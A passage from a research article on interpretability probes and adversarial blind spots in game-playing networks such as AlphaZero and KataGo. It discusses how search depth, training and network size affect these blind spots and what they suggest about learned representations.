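McGrath and colleagues drew their positions from 100,000 human games. For each numerical concept, they used 100,000 positions for training and 30,000 for testing. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, because otherwise a probe could score well on a rare concept by always predicting its absence.

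They also ran two controls. In one, the probe had to predict random numbers assigned to the positions, which it could do only by fitting noise. In the other, it received the raw board instead of the activations. Each layer computes its activations from the board, so it can't contain any information that the board lacks. A probe that does better on a layer than on the raw board therefore shows that the network has made the concept easier to extract.

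### What AlphaZero's layers contain

McGrath and colleagues repeated the process for every layer and for many stages of a training run of a million steps. The fully trained network showed several different patterns:

| Concept | What the probe could read |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total evaluation | r² above 0.75 after ten layers |
| The opponent threatens mate in one | Accuracy rises throughout the network |
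| Stockfish 8's scores for threats and material | Accuracy peaks in an early layer, then drops sharply |
| Number of pawns on the same colour as a player's only bishop | Low accuracy in every layer |

Probes could hardly predict Stockfish's evaluation early in the network's training. Their accuracy began to rise substantially after 16,000 training steps and levelled off at about 128,000. Many other concepts became easier to predict starting at about 32,000 steps. A second training run gave similar results.

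The mate threat depends on a move the opponent hasn't played yet, so the network itself must do some lookahead before MCTS begins.

The drop in later layers is harder to interpret. AlphaZero may use the information and then discard it, or it may keep it in a form that a linear probe can't read. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports a similar decline in chess transformers, where probes for human concepts reached up to 85% accuracy in early layers and did worse in deeper ones. The paper interprets this as a move away from human concepts, but accuracy could also fall because the network stores those concepts differently in deeper layers.

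Pawn concepts made up a disproportionate share of those that the probes predicted poorly, which complicates the study of fortresses, since many depend on pawn structure. The low scores don't show that AlphaZero ignores pawn structure, because they may reflect a limitation of the probes. A board usually has more pawns than other pieces, so information about them may be spread over more activations, and the penalty on a probe's weights discourages it from using them all.

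### From concepts to the predicted result

McGrath and colleagues also reversed the direction. Instead of predicting concepts from activations, they predicted the value head's output from the concepts, using

v̂(x) = tanh(wᵀc(x) + b).

Here c(x) is a list of concept values, and tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and +1. When the list contained only the difference between the two sides' counts of each piece, the weights approached the usual piece values after 128,000 training steps. A second version used six of Stockfish's broader concepts. In that version, material began to matter at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000. Control of space came later and had little weight.

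Kramnik, the former world champion and a co-author, found much the same order in AlphaZero's play. Before seeing the other results, he examined random samples of 100 games between versions from different stages of training. He thought the version from 16,000 steps lost to the one from 32,000 mainly because it misjudged material, and that the versions from 32,000 and 64,000 steps differed mainly in king safety.

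McGrath and colleagues report the weights in this model, but not how closely its predictions matched AlphaZero's. The weights therefore show the relative importance of the six concepts, but not how well the concepts together explain AlphaZero's evaluations.

A model that closely matches the network on ordinary positions could still miss a blind spot, because one position like Penrose's 2017 puzzle, where AlphaZero's raw prediction went against the material balance, would hardly change the model's average error over 30,000 positions.

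### What a probe's worst errors have in common

McGrath and colleagues examined the worst 0.05% of predictions, about 15 positions, from the probe that predicted Stockfish's evaluation from layer 10. In 12 of them, the probe's score favoured White more than Stockfish's did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

Stockfish's evaluation function can count a queen that is about to be captured, because quiescence search will play out the capture. AlphaZero has no quiescence search, so its network benefits from accounting for the capture. The probe had picked up this information, which made its prediction of Stockfish's score worse.

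The positions came from the first combination of concept, layer and training stage that the researchers tried, so they weren't chosen to make a point. The same approach could help find blind spots, by collecting the positions where two evaluation functions disagree most and looking for a shared feature. It would miss any error that both functions make. This limitation matters for Stockfish and Leela, because Stockfish learns from positions that Leela has scored.

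### Comparing probes with play in Hex

A concept that a probe can read from a network may have no effect on the network's output. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested both what an AlphaZero-style Hex program represented and what it did, at 21 stages of its training. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board, and each tries to build a chain between their own two edges. The game has no captures or draws.

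Hex players learn standard patterns. In a bridge, two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the owner fills the other and connects the pieces, much as with a bamboo joint in Go. The researchers tested nine patterns, including bridges, larger connections, ladders and dead cells. A dead cell can't affect the result, whichever player fills it.

For each concept, they generated 2,500 boards. They placed the pattern on a board and added random enemy pieces. To make boards without the pattern, they kept the same number of pieces but scattered the ones that had formed it.

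Their control was stricter than a random target. They scrambled the cells of every board using the same random rearrangement, then trained a second probe on the program's activations for the scrambled boards. These boards held the same information but no meaningful Hex patterns. Selectivity is the first probe's accuracy minus the second's. If the first probe is right 95% of the time and the second 70%, the selectivity is 25 percentage points.

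The behavioural tests used 100 boards per concept. For the patterns that help their owner, the researchers set up positions in which the opponent attacks the connection and the program wins only if it replies correctly. By the end of training, the program could use all of these patterns to win. The probes could read them too, but the two kinds of test didn't always agree:

- **Timing.** The program began to improve on the behavioural tests before the probes became more accurate. Lovering and colleagues think that MCTS found the right moves first and the network then learned them by imitating the search. A program can therefore use a concept that its network doesn't yet represent well.
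- **Ladders.** The probes easily detected two ladder patterns, but the control probes did well too, so selectivity was low. The researchers suggest that these patterns have few possible arrangements because they lie along the edge. The program could use them to win despite the low selectivity.
- **Dead cells.** At the end of training, the program still filled cells that it should have avoided in about a quarter of the tests. The probes also read these concepts less well than the others. But a wasted move costs nothing if the result is already settled, so the program may have had no reason to learn to avoid them.

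Probes detected a pattern best in the final layers when completing it would win immediately, and in the middle layers when it was only useful later in the game. Probing only the last layer could therefore miss the kind of long-term information needed to recognise a fortress.

Lovering and colleagues didn't check whether the program misplayed the boards where the probe failed. Their results show that representing a concept and using it tend to develop together, but not that one causes the other.

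### Probing Stockfish and testing the probes

For several years, Stockfish contained both a neural network and its old handwritten evaluation, so Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, could probe the network and also compare its scores with the handwritten ones. For the comparison, they fitted a linear model to each evaluation and estimated each concept's contribution, averaged over the possible combinations of the other concepts.

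Concept probes showed that a chess network could detect certain threats without search. The network also put more emphasis on dynamic features of a position than a handwritten evaluation function did, and it judged king safety differently.

One handwritten concept, Winnable, is directly relevant to fortresses. It reduced the score in endings known to be hard to win, such as queen against rook or those with bishops on opposite colours. This partly corrected for material counts, which don't show whether a side can make progress, but Winnable worked from a list of known endings, so it couldn't detect a new kind of blockade.

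In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson tested whether a probe's accuracy shows how important a concept is to the engine. They removed every position with a given concept from the training data, trained a new network on the rest, and measured its strength in games. If the concept matters, the new network should play worse.

Pálsson and Björnsson did this for six concepts. Some, such as having the only queen or the only pair of bishops, matter a great deal in chess. They made up another, having exactly five pawns on dark squares, because it should be irrelevant. They concluded that the accuracy of linear probes is a somewhat unreliable guide to a concept's importance. Pálsson's (2024) thesis, *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta*, which includes this work, describes probe accuracy and importance as only moderately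 correlated.

Stockfish's network is shallow, and the researchers probed it after two layers, where many facts about the board carried over from the input are still fairly easy to recover. A probe can detect such a fact whether or not the later layers use it.

Their measure of importance also has a weakness. Removing all positions with a bishop pair removes everything else the network could have learned from them. The researchers checked for such side effects by testing whether the new networks still gave the pieces sensible relative values, but this test would not catch all of them.

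Some researchers recommend more complex probes, such as small neural networks, alongside tests that remove a concept. A more complex probe can find information that a linear one misses, but it may also work out the concept for itself. Given enough capacity and training, a probe could learn to detect a fortress from the raw board, so its success would not show that the engine represents fortresses.

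### Concepts that people lack

All these probes start from concepts that people already have. McGrath and colleagues also tried to find patterns without naming them first. They compressed each layer's activations into 36 components, for a total of 720 across all layers, and looked at which squares each one highlighted. One component in layer 3 appeared to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most components in the later layers remain unexplained.

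Researchers have since searched AlphaZero for useful ideas that human players lack, the reverse of blind spots in engines. According to the summary in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026), the researchers compared AlphaZero's activations along strong and weak lines from its search and looked for features that separated them. They kept a feature only if another program could learn it and it showed up more clearly in AlphaZero's games than in human ones.

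In one experiment, researchers showed four grandmasters examples of concepts from a game network and tested whether the players could work out the ideas. Pálsson and Björnsson describe the teaching as successful. Because only four players took part, the experiment is better evidence that such concepts exist and can be taught than of how much players in general would gain.

Press and Golubev themselves look for concepts without reading a network's activations at all. A language model writes a short program, called a motif, that returns true or false for any position. They test each motif on 100,000 positions that Stockfish scores as better for the player to move and 100,000 that it scores as worse. The motif's usefulness is

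Δ(f) = P(f is true | better) − P(f is true | worse).

The motif "The player to move is ahead in material", for example, is true in 61.5% of the better positions and 5.5% of the worse ones, so its Δ is 56 percentage points. The system keeps motifs with a Δ above one point, unless they overlap too much with a stronger motif. The language model gets feedback after each attempt and tries again, for 100 rounds.

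To explain a move, the system picks motifs that are generally useful and also separate the positions that follow the best move from those that follow a weaker one. Press and Golubev score these motifs on new positions. The test includes near misses, in which play starts with the best move but a later error loses the advantage. A motif that only describes where one pawn stands will usually fail on near misses.

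Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1% when it simply proposed motifs and 29.6% with the new method. A method that bases its commentary on probes of Leela scored 5.1% with the same language model. This doesn't test the probes directly, because the language model had to turn them into commentary and then turn the commentary into code.

Human judgements were less clear. In 232 choices between explanations, fifteen titled chess players picked those from the new method 59.9% of the time. The 95% confidence interval ran from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the players may have had no preference.

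The method also worked in Go, where KataGo supplied the scores. Some of the motifs it found compare how many stones each side has in groups with only one or two liberties. This comparison is close to the information KataGo needs to evaluate a loop, but the motifs describe patterns in KataGo's scores rather than how KataGo calculates them.

Motifs judged by how well they match Stockfish's scores can also inherit its errors. If Stockfish scores a drawn fortress at +2, the fortress counts as a better position, and a motif for extra material gets credit for matching the wrong score. To study blind spots this way, researchers would have to replace the engine's scores with known results. They could then look for motifs that separate the positions an engine gets right from those it gets wrong.

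### Probing for a fortress or a loop

McGrath and colleagues' list of concepts doesn't include fortresses. The nearest concept is true when a player has a passed pawn on the edge of the board and a bishop of the same colour as the pawn's promotion square. In the simplest fortress, the bishop has the wrong colour, so the concept is false. But it is also false whenever the player has no bishop or no such pawn, as in most positions, so even a perfect probe for it couldn't pick out the fortress.

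The work on loops in KataGo compared activations between pairs of boards, as with the channels in layer 26, rather than fitting a probe and testing it on new positions. Pálsson and Björnsson mention a probing study of Go by Tomlin and colleagues, who took their concepts from words in game commentary. Those concepts were easiest to read in later layers, and simple local patterns in earlier ones. Dangerous loops are not small local patterns, and commentators don't often discuss them.

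A loop probe would be hard to train because dangerous loops are rare. At the rough rate used earlier of one position in 5,000, a random sample of 100,000 positions would contain about 20. McGrath and colleagues had at least 25,000 positive examples for each yes-or-no concept. Researchers would have to compose loop positions, as Lovering and colleagues composed positions for Hex, or take them from games against an adversary.

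A probe trained on a balanced set can also look better than it is. For example, a probe might be right 95% of the time, both on positions with a dangerous loop and on those without. If only one in 5,000 ordinary positions has such a loop, the probe would probably find it but also flag about 250 harmless positions. It might still be good enough for studying the network, but it would raise too many false alarms to be useful for warning a player.

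The probe might also learn a feature that often accompanies the concept. If most fortresses in a collection have many blocked pawns, a probe that detects blocked pawns would score well without distinguishing a real fortress from a position that the attacker can break. A better test would use pairs of positions that differ by one pawn, where only one is a fortress. It would also keep whole families of positions out of the training set, because a probe could fail on an unfamiliar pawn wall just as AlphaZero did.

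Suppose a linear probe passed this test and found that AlphaZero represents a fortress it scores as a win. That would suggest that the error arises after the layer containing the information, but it would not show that the network uses the information anywhere. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the score changes, as in the experiment on ladders in Leela Zero. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) evaluates the use of probes to make such changes in a transformer trained on chess move sequences. McGrath and colleagues warn that an edit can push a network into a state it would never reach in play, so a strange output may come from the edit and not from the concept.

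The linear probe could fail to detect the fortress for several reasons. The network might not represent the fortress at all, or it might represent it in another layer, across too many activations, or in a nonlinear form. The probe might also have been trained on too few examples. A more complex probe could rule out some of these explanations, and running the same probe on an untrained network would help show whether the engine had learned to represent the fortress or the probe had learned to identify it on its own.

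## Whether larger networks and deeper search remove the errors

Developers usually improve an engine by scaling it up, which can mean letting it search more, training it for longer, enlarging its network or widening the range of positions it trains on. Any of these can lower the engine's average error rate without reducing the number of kinds of position it misjudges. Scaling up could also leave every blind spot in place and only make them harder to find. A higher Elo rating is therefore good evidence that an engine makes fewer errors on average, but not that it has fewer blind spots.

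### More search against the original attack

The original cyclic adversary offers a clean test of search, because KataGo's network stays the same and only the number of visits changes. Wang and colleagues measured how often it beat the June 2022 network:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
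| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Deeper search reduces the errors, but slowly. With ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost nearly three games in four.

The adversary's Elo lead over KataGo fell from about 620 points at 4,096 visits to 164 at ten million, or about 135 points for each tenfold increase in KataGo's search. Extra search helps KataGo much more against ordinary opponents. Wang and colleagues estimate that an older KataGo network gains about 834 points when its search grows from 1,600 to 80,000 visits, or about 490 points per tenfold increase.

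If KataGo kept gaining 135 Elo points against the adversary with each tenfold increase in visits, it would win half its games at about 160 million visits per move. Cutting the adversary's win rate to 10% would take about 100 billion visits, or more than a year of computing per move on the same hardware.

This extrapolation is rough. With 50 games, a win rate of 72% has a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 84%, which overlaps heavily with the interval for 82%. KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads at once to reach ten million visits but only 10 to reach one million, and extra threads tend to weaken a search of a given size.

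The adversary could also have played better. It had trained against KataGo at no more than 131,072 visits, and it predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo didn't search at all. It lost nine of the 50 games at a million visits, but in five of those it made a mistake from a winning position. When Wang and colleagues made it simulate some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five, though one position needed 100,000 simulated visits. Winning those games would have raised its win rate from 82% to 92%. The win rate of an adversary trained against larger searches might therefore fall even more slowly as KataGo searches more.

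### Positions that a billion visits don't fix

Attackers may win less often against KataGo at deeper search because it builds fewer loops, not necessarily because it judges them better. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and is therefore less likely to eat a poisonous one.

To test KataGo's judgement directly, the team's Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits. In each game he found the last position in which KataGo could still have won, and the researchers then gave it more search:

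| Visits | Positions where KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

Those games came from an early version of the adversary, which had trained against opponents using at most 256 visits. The finished adversary set longer traps when KataGo searched more. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 8.4 moves beforehand, compared with 6.4 moves at 1,600 visits. Extra search therefore helps less once an adversary learns to set up the capture further in advance.

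The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. These positions are harder than average because they came from lost games, but a billion visits is about a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other.

### More search after training on loops

KataGo's developers have since trained it on loops, and Tseng and colleagues trained their own version through nine rounds of attack and defence. The table compares how often different attacks win as the defended networks search more. The last column converts the win rates to Elo leads, as above.

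| KataGo network | Attack | Smaller search | Larger search | Elo lost per tenfold search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 (undefended) | Original | 97% at 4,096 | 72% at 10 million | 135 |
| December 2023 | Trained against this network | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 230 |
| May 2024 | Larger loop | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 125 |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 100 |
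| After nine rounds | Bamboo joints | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 890 |
| After nine rounds | Stalling | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 1,010 |

The stalling adversary passes on its first few moves and then builds a loop like the others.

The last three rows are all attacks on the same network. The ninth adversary's results show that a few thousand visits didn't make it nearly safe, though Tseng and colleagues might have concluded that they did if they had tested it only with bamboo joints and stalling. All three adversaries had trained against at most 512 visits, so practice against larger searches doesn't explain the difference.

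Tseng and colleagues suggest comparing an adversary with a copy of the victim that uses a fixed amount of search. If the victim needs much more search to beat the adversary than to beat the copy, search is a poor defence against that attack. By this standard, none of their defended networks did well against its strongest adversary.

### Longer training

Wang and colleagues tested their adversary against networks from three stages of KataGo's training, all playing without search. An attack that worked on the June 2022 network also worked on one from about a quarter of the way through training. It worked poorly on a much earlier network, even though that network was far weaker.

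The earliest network probably didn't evaluate loops any more accurately. In the games the researchers examined, it made many defensive moves when it was far ahead, much as human beginners do. Most were unnecessary, but some happened to save the group under attack. The network also misjudged liberties in many kinds of position, so the adversary, early in its training, beat it with short traps that followed no consistent plan.

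Training removed some simple weaknesses. Without search, the KataGo network from a quarter of the way through training lost every game to two simple programs, one that played random legal moves and one that played random moves near the edge. Against the June 2022 network, the edge program won 45% of its games when KataGo played Black, and no other simple program did as well. These programs mostly relied on KataGo passing too early, and they stopped working well once it used a few visits of search.

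These comparisons don't isolate training, because KataGo's developers enlarged the network as they trained it. The three networks have 6, 20 and 40 blocks.

An older network can also resist an attack just because the attack was built for a newer one. The passing adversary eventually beat the June 2022 network in almost every game, but its win rate against the network from a quarter of the way through training fell to about 22%. An adversary trained against that older network did better against it than against the newer one. Wang and colleagues conclude that different stages of training have their own vulnerabilities.

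### The cost of a new attack

If blind spots become rarer or harder to exploit, finding an attack should take more computing power. The table gives the compute spent on each attack, in days on a V100 graphics processor, and the win rate it reached when KataGo used 4,096 visits:

| KataGo network | New training for the attack | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 750 days | 65% |
| June 2022 | 1,206 days | 94% |
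| May 2023 | 1,155 days | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1,098 days | 65% |
| May 2024 | 293 days | 75% |

The first two rows show one adversary, trained from random weights, at two points in its training. The other adversaries continued training from existing ones, so their total training compute was higher.

Up to May 2023, the defence seemed to make attacks require much more training. Even with a head start, an attack reached half the win rate after about the same amount of new training. Wang and colleagues estimated by eye that reaching a 90% win rate against the May 2023 network would take about 10,000 days. But Tseng and colleagues needed 293 days to reach 75% against the stronger network of May 2024.

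Their May 2024 adversary also did better against the December 2023 network than the adversary trained specifically to beat it, winning 35% of its games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27%. The December network was therefore easier to attack than the 1,098 days suggested. Tseng and colleagues think the adversary trained against it may have settled by chance on a narrow type of loop that was hard to improve.

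One definition of a network's robustness is the least compute that any training method would need to produce an adversary with a given win rate. An experiment can only put an upper limit on this number, because a better method might need less. Even without an experiment, the compute used to train the network is an upper limit for a 50% win rate, since an identical copy would win half the games.

An attack that fails or takes a lot of compute is weak evidence that a network is safe, partly because an adversary's progress in training is hard to predict. The original adversary improved little for several hundred GPU days, then suddenly learned to beat opponents using large searches. Another adversary, which started from KataGo's own weights, made no visible progress in 50 million training steps.

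### Why larger networks learn rare positions last

A larger network can learn more, but it doesn't necessarily learn what its developers most want it to. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, studied this in AlphaZero-style programs for Connect Four and three other board games. They counted how often each position came up in self-play and ranked the positions from most to least common. The frequency of the position at rank n roughly followed Zipf's law,

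S(n) ∝ 1 / n^α,

with α between about 0.8 and 1. With α = 1, the hundredth most common position comes up a hundredth as often as the most common one.

Branching explains most of this pattern. If each position has b equally likely moves, then after k moves there are bᵏ positions, and each appears in one game in bᵏ. These positions also have ranks of about bᵏ, so frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank. Neumann and Gros found that even random play produces a similar pattern.

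They compared their results with a theory of language models, in which a network learns separate skills in order of frequency until it runs out of capacity. Suppose there are a million kinds of position, with frequencies proportional to 1/rank, and a network masters only the most common ones:

| Kinds mastered | Share of positions in play that remain unmastered |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 32% |
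| 100,000 | 16% |

Each tenfold increase in capacity lowers the unmastered share by 16 percentage points, so the average improves steadily. But none of the three networks in the table learns the kind of position ranked 500,000th by frequency. On this theory, learning it would take a network with 500 times the capacity of the first. If this kind of position came up ten times as often, it would rank about 50,000th, and the third network would have learned it.

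The programs behaved partly as the theory predicts. In Connect Four, the value head's error grew as positions became rarer. This is surprising because the common positions are mostly openings, which take a conventional solver exponentially longer to solve than the rare ones. Frequency therefore affected accuracy more than difficulty did, which may help explain how an engine can play superbly and still misjudge a position that an amateur finds easy.

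*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a similar failure in Go, though on a problem that experienced players also find hard. Black can save a group by letting White capture several stones and then capturing in return. An AlphaZero-style network scored one position from the problem at 0.99 for White, and the paper suggests that such patterns were too rare in its training data. Exact search can still solve a local problem like this one, and the faster of two solvers needed 46,557 positions to do so.

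The theory only partly fits board games. It assumes that skills are separate and that a network learns each one all at once, but the error in Connect Four rose smoothly with rank. Neumann and Gros ranked exact positions, whereas a blind spot covers a class of positions. Two loop fights almost never produce the same board, so the effective frequency of loops as a class depends on how much the network transfers what it learns from one fight to another. Neumann and Gros also used small networks, with three hidden layers and no convolution.

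KataGo provides some evidence, at a larger scale, that enlarging the network doesn't fix the problem. The original adversary trained against a 40-block network, but it also won all 50 of its games at 200 visits against a 60-block network from December 2022, before KataGo had trained on loops. The 60-block network had some extra training, more channels per layer, and roughly 2.3 times as many weights in its main blocks.

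KataGo then started training on loop positions. Wang and colleagues tracked three network designs, with 40, 60 and 18 blocks, trained on the same self-play games. The original adversary's win rate fell at about the same rate against all three with more training data. For this attack, adding loop positions mattered much more than the size or design of the network, though newly trained adversaries could still win.

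### When a larger network plays worse

In two of the games that Neumann and Gros studied, checkers and Oware, playing strength rose with network size and then fell. In Oware, players move seeds around 12 pits and capture them.

In both games, players capture pieces until few remain, so many different games end in the same small set of positions. In Oware, for example, three seeds can be arranged in the 12 pits in only 12³ = 1,728 ways, if the seeds are counted as distinct. Late positions are therefore among the most common in the training data. The most common positions in Oware are openings, but more than 80% of those ranked below about 160th in frequency are late positions.

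Larger networks evaluated these late positions better but did worse on the openings. This was a bad trade, because a search can easily solve a nearly finished game, while mistakes in the opening are harder to correct. The largest Oware network improved on early positions at first, then got worse at them towards the end of training.

Neumann and Gros suggest that the network forgot the openings because their values kept changing. The result of an opening depends on how well both players continue, so the training target shifts as the program improves, while the result of a nearly finished game hardly depends on the players' strength. Changing targets may also leave some of a network's units inactive, which reduces its capacity to relearn the openings. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and removing all late positions from the training data didn't solve the problem.

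The same decline is less likely in chess and Go, because their games don't narrow to a small set of common endings. A game of Go ends with a crowded board, and checkmate can happen with many pieces left. But the results from Oware and checkers show that a larger network can lose accuracy on important positions while its average error falls.

### Larger chess networks

Larger chess networks make clearly fewer ordinary errors. Monroe and Chalmers compared two of their transformers, CF-6M and CF-240M, with AlphaZero and with three transformers that Ruoss and colleagues had trained on positions scored by Stockfish (the GC networks). The numbers in the names are approximate parameter counts in millions. Each program either played the policy head's first choice or evaluated the position after every legal move and played the move with the best result.

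| Network | How it chose a move | Elo | Puzzles failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-6M | Policy | 2105 | 34.7% |
| CF-240M | Policy | 2347 | 6.5% |
| CF-240M | Evaluation | 2385 | 2.4% |
| GC-9M | Evaluation | 2007 | 14.5% |
| GC-136M | Evaluation | 2224 | 7.9% |
| GC-270M | Evaluation | 2299 | 6.5% |
| AlphaZero | Policy | 1620 | 39.0% |
| AlphaZero | Evaluation | 1853 | 17.9% |

CF-240M failed less than a fifth as many puzzles as CF-6M when both used the policy head. But it had also trained on about 500 million games, compared with 53 million for CF-6M, so the difference can't be attributed to size alone. In the GC networks, increasing the number of parameters from 9 million to 136 million nearly halved the failures, and doubling that number reduced them by about another sixth.

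Looking one move ahead also cut AlphaZero's failures from 39.0% to 17.9% without changing the network. A higher Elo rating doesn't always mean fewer failed puzzles. CF-6M had a higher rating than GC-9M but failed more than twice as many puzzles, partly because it didn't look ahead.

These puzzles test whether a program can find a sequence of winning moves, so they don't show whether larger networks misjudge fewer kinds of fortress. CF-240M recognised one fortress that Stockfish missed, but Monroe and Chalmers didn't report how CF-6M judged the same position. Monroe and colleagues later compared networks with 5, 23 and 79 million parameters, but they measured how often each predicted a human player's move, which rose from 55.4% to 57.1%. A network can do better on that test by predicting human mistakes, so the result is little evidence about blind spots.

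Extra search helped Stockfish 15 more than Stockfish 8 on the 53 blocked positions and fortresses that Zahavy and colleagues collected, but Stockfish 15 still misjudged about 23 of them after 20 minutes. Stockfish gained a neural evaluation function and many search improvements between those versions, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

### Separating size from design and data

A better design can improve a network as much as making it larger. Monroe and Chalmers report that doubling a network the size of CF-6M makes it about 1.5 percentage points better at predicting the moves in its training data. Changing how the network represents the relative positions of squares improved this by 1.83 points with almost no increase in size. On a 9×9 Go board, Ju and colleagues got their best results from a hybrid with 6.0 million parameters. It beat a convolutional network with 7.1 million,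 though the hybrid took about 50% longer per evaluation.

How often each position appears in training also matters. Neumann and Gros cite an experiment in which Ruoss and colleagues trained two chess networks on the same collection of positions. In one network's training data, positions appeared as often as they occurred in human games, while in the other's, every distinct position appeared equally often. The second network solved more puzzles, even though its training data was less like ordinary play.

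No published study seems to have varied network size alone and trained a new adversary against each network. A fair test would train networks of one design in several sizes on the same games, and give each adversary the same computing power and starting point. It would also need several adversaries per network, because two attacks on the same KataGo network can differ as much as the ninth adversary and the one that uses bamboo joints do.

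## What these errors show about learned representations

A network's representation of a concept is the pattern of internal activations that carries information about it. KataGo's trouble with loops suggests a flaw in how it represents a safe group, but people disagree about what the flaw is. KataGo may have learned a collection of rules of thumb that work only in common positions, or a general procedure with a gap in it. Or it may represent something more useful for play than the human concept of a safe group.

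### Rules of thumb

Leela Zero, which doesn't receive liberty counts as input, sometimes can't tell that a large group has one liberty left. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of ladders in Leela Zero, Wu took this as a sign that such networks pile heuristics on heuristics. The result almost always works, but cases vary so much that the network can keep getting rare ones wrong. As far as Wu could tell, supplying liberty counts as input removed this particular fault, but KataGo, which receives those counts, still misjudges loops.

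In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined heuristics neuron by neuron in a simpler setting, studying how four language models complete arithmetic prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Using activation patching, they found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce correct answers. One of these neurons fires when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to simple patterns of this kind.

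Each neuron slightly raises the scores of some answers. Suppose one raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another raises those ending in 8, and a third raises those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three, so it gets the highest score, although no neuron performs the subtraction.

To test this account, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on the matching prompts and by less on other prompts. The prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, so its errors didn't come from a lack of heuristics. But those neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's score.

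In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined two of the same models and a close relative of a third, and found something more like an algorithm. The models represent a number by its position on a line and on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, 7 and 17 share a point, and adding 5 to 7 means moving 5 steps around the circle to 2, the last digit of 12. Deleting these components from the activations harmed addition about as much as deleting the activations entirely.

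The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that reads the circle with period 10 will fire for results with a certain last digit, so it looks like a heuristic when examined alone. But one of the models, GPT-J, correctly added two numbers below 100 only 80.5% of the time, so it doesn't carry out any exact method reliably.

### General procedures

Modular addition gives clearer evidence that a network can learn a method that covers every case. The task is to add two numbers, divide their sum by a fixed number, and give the remainder, as on a clock face. Researchers train a network on some of the possible problems and test it on the rest.

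The general method can take a long time to appear. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on the related task of division modulo 97. It learned its training examples in fewer than 1,000 steps but got almost none of the other problems right for tens of thousands more. It reached 99% accuracy on them at about step 79,000. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

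Earlier studies of modular addition had found two methods that seemed different, sometimes in the same network. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one algorithm. Each neuron learns a wave with some frequency f, and the score for a possible answer k is roughly

h(k) = Σ cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n),

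summed over the frequencies the network has learned. The correct answer makes every term equal 1. A wrong answer may come close to 1 at one frequency but is unlikely to do so at all of them. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of n.

Networks that learn modular addition combine many weak clues to pick out one answer, much like the heuristics for subtraction. The important difference is whether the clues cover every case. No kind of problem is rare in modular addition, so a method that fails on one kind lowers the network's accuracy throughout training. Large loops are rare in Go, so a method that fails only on them has almost no effect on the network's training performance.

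A network can also learn to plan. In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) study a network that learned the game by trial and error. Probes can predict its future moves from its activations, and editing these plans in experiments changed what it did. Giving the network more time to compute, by showing it the first image of a level ten times, raised its success rate by 4.7%.

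This network is recurrent, meaning it applies the same weights repeatedly. Each of KataGo's layers has its own weights, which may make it harder to learn a single step that works at any distance.

If Wu is right that KataGo passes running totals from stone to stone, it too has learned a fairly general procedure, which fails only on large loops. Programmers make a similar mistake when they forget to mark visited points in code that explores a map of connected points.

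### Whether liberties are the right yardstick

Alternatively, a literal liberty count may be the wrong thing to look for, as Wu's idea of fighting liberties suggests. A group might have four fighting liberties against one opposing group and six against another, because some of the moves needed to capture it matter in only one of the fights. A network that represents these numbers could play better as a result, yet do badly on a probe for literal liberties.

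That is a good reason to be careful with probes, but the errors on loops are still errors. The value head is trained to predict who will win, and it predicts a near-certain win for a side that is about to lose a huge group. That prediction is wrong by the standard used in training, whatever concept the network uses to make it.

### The natural abstraction dispute

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, some concepts are attractors that very different learners converge on. The concept of a tree could vary slightly in countless ways, but on this view learners settle on the usual version.

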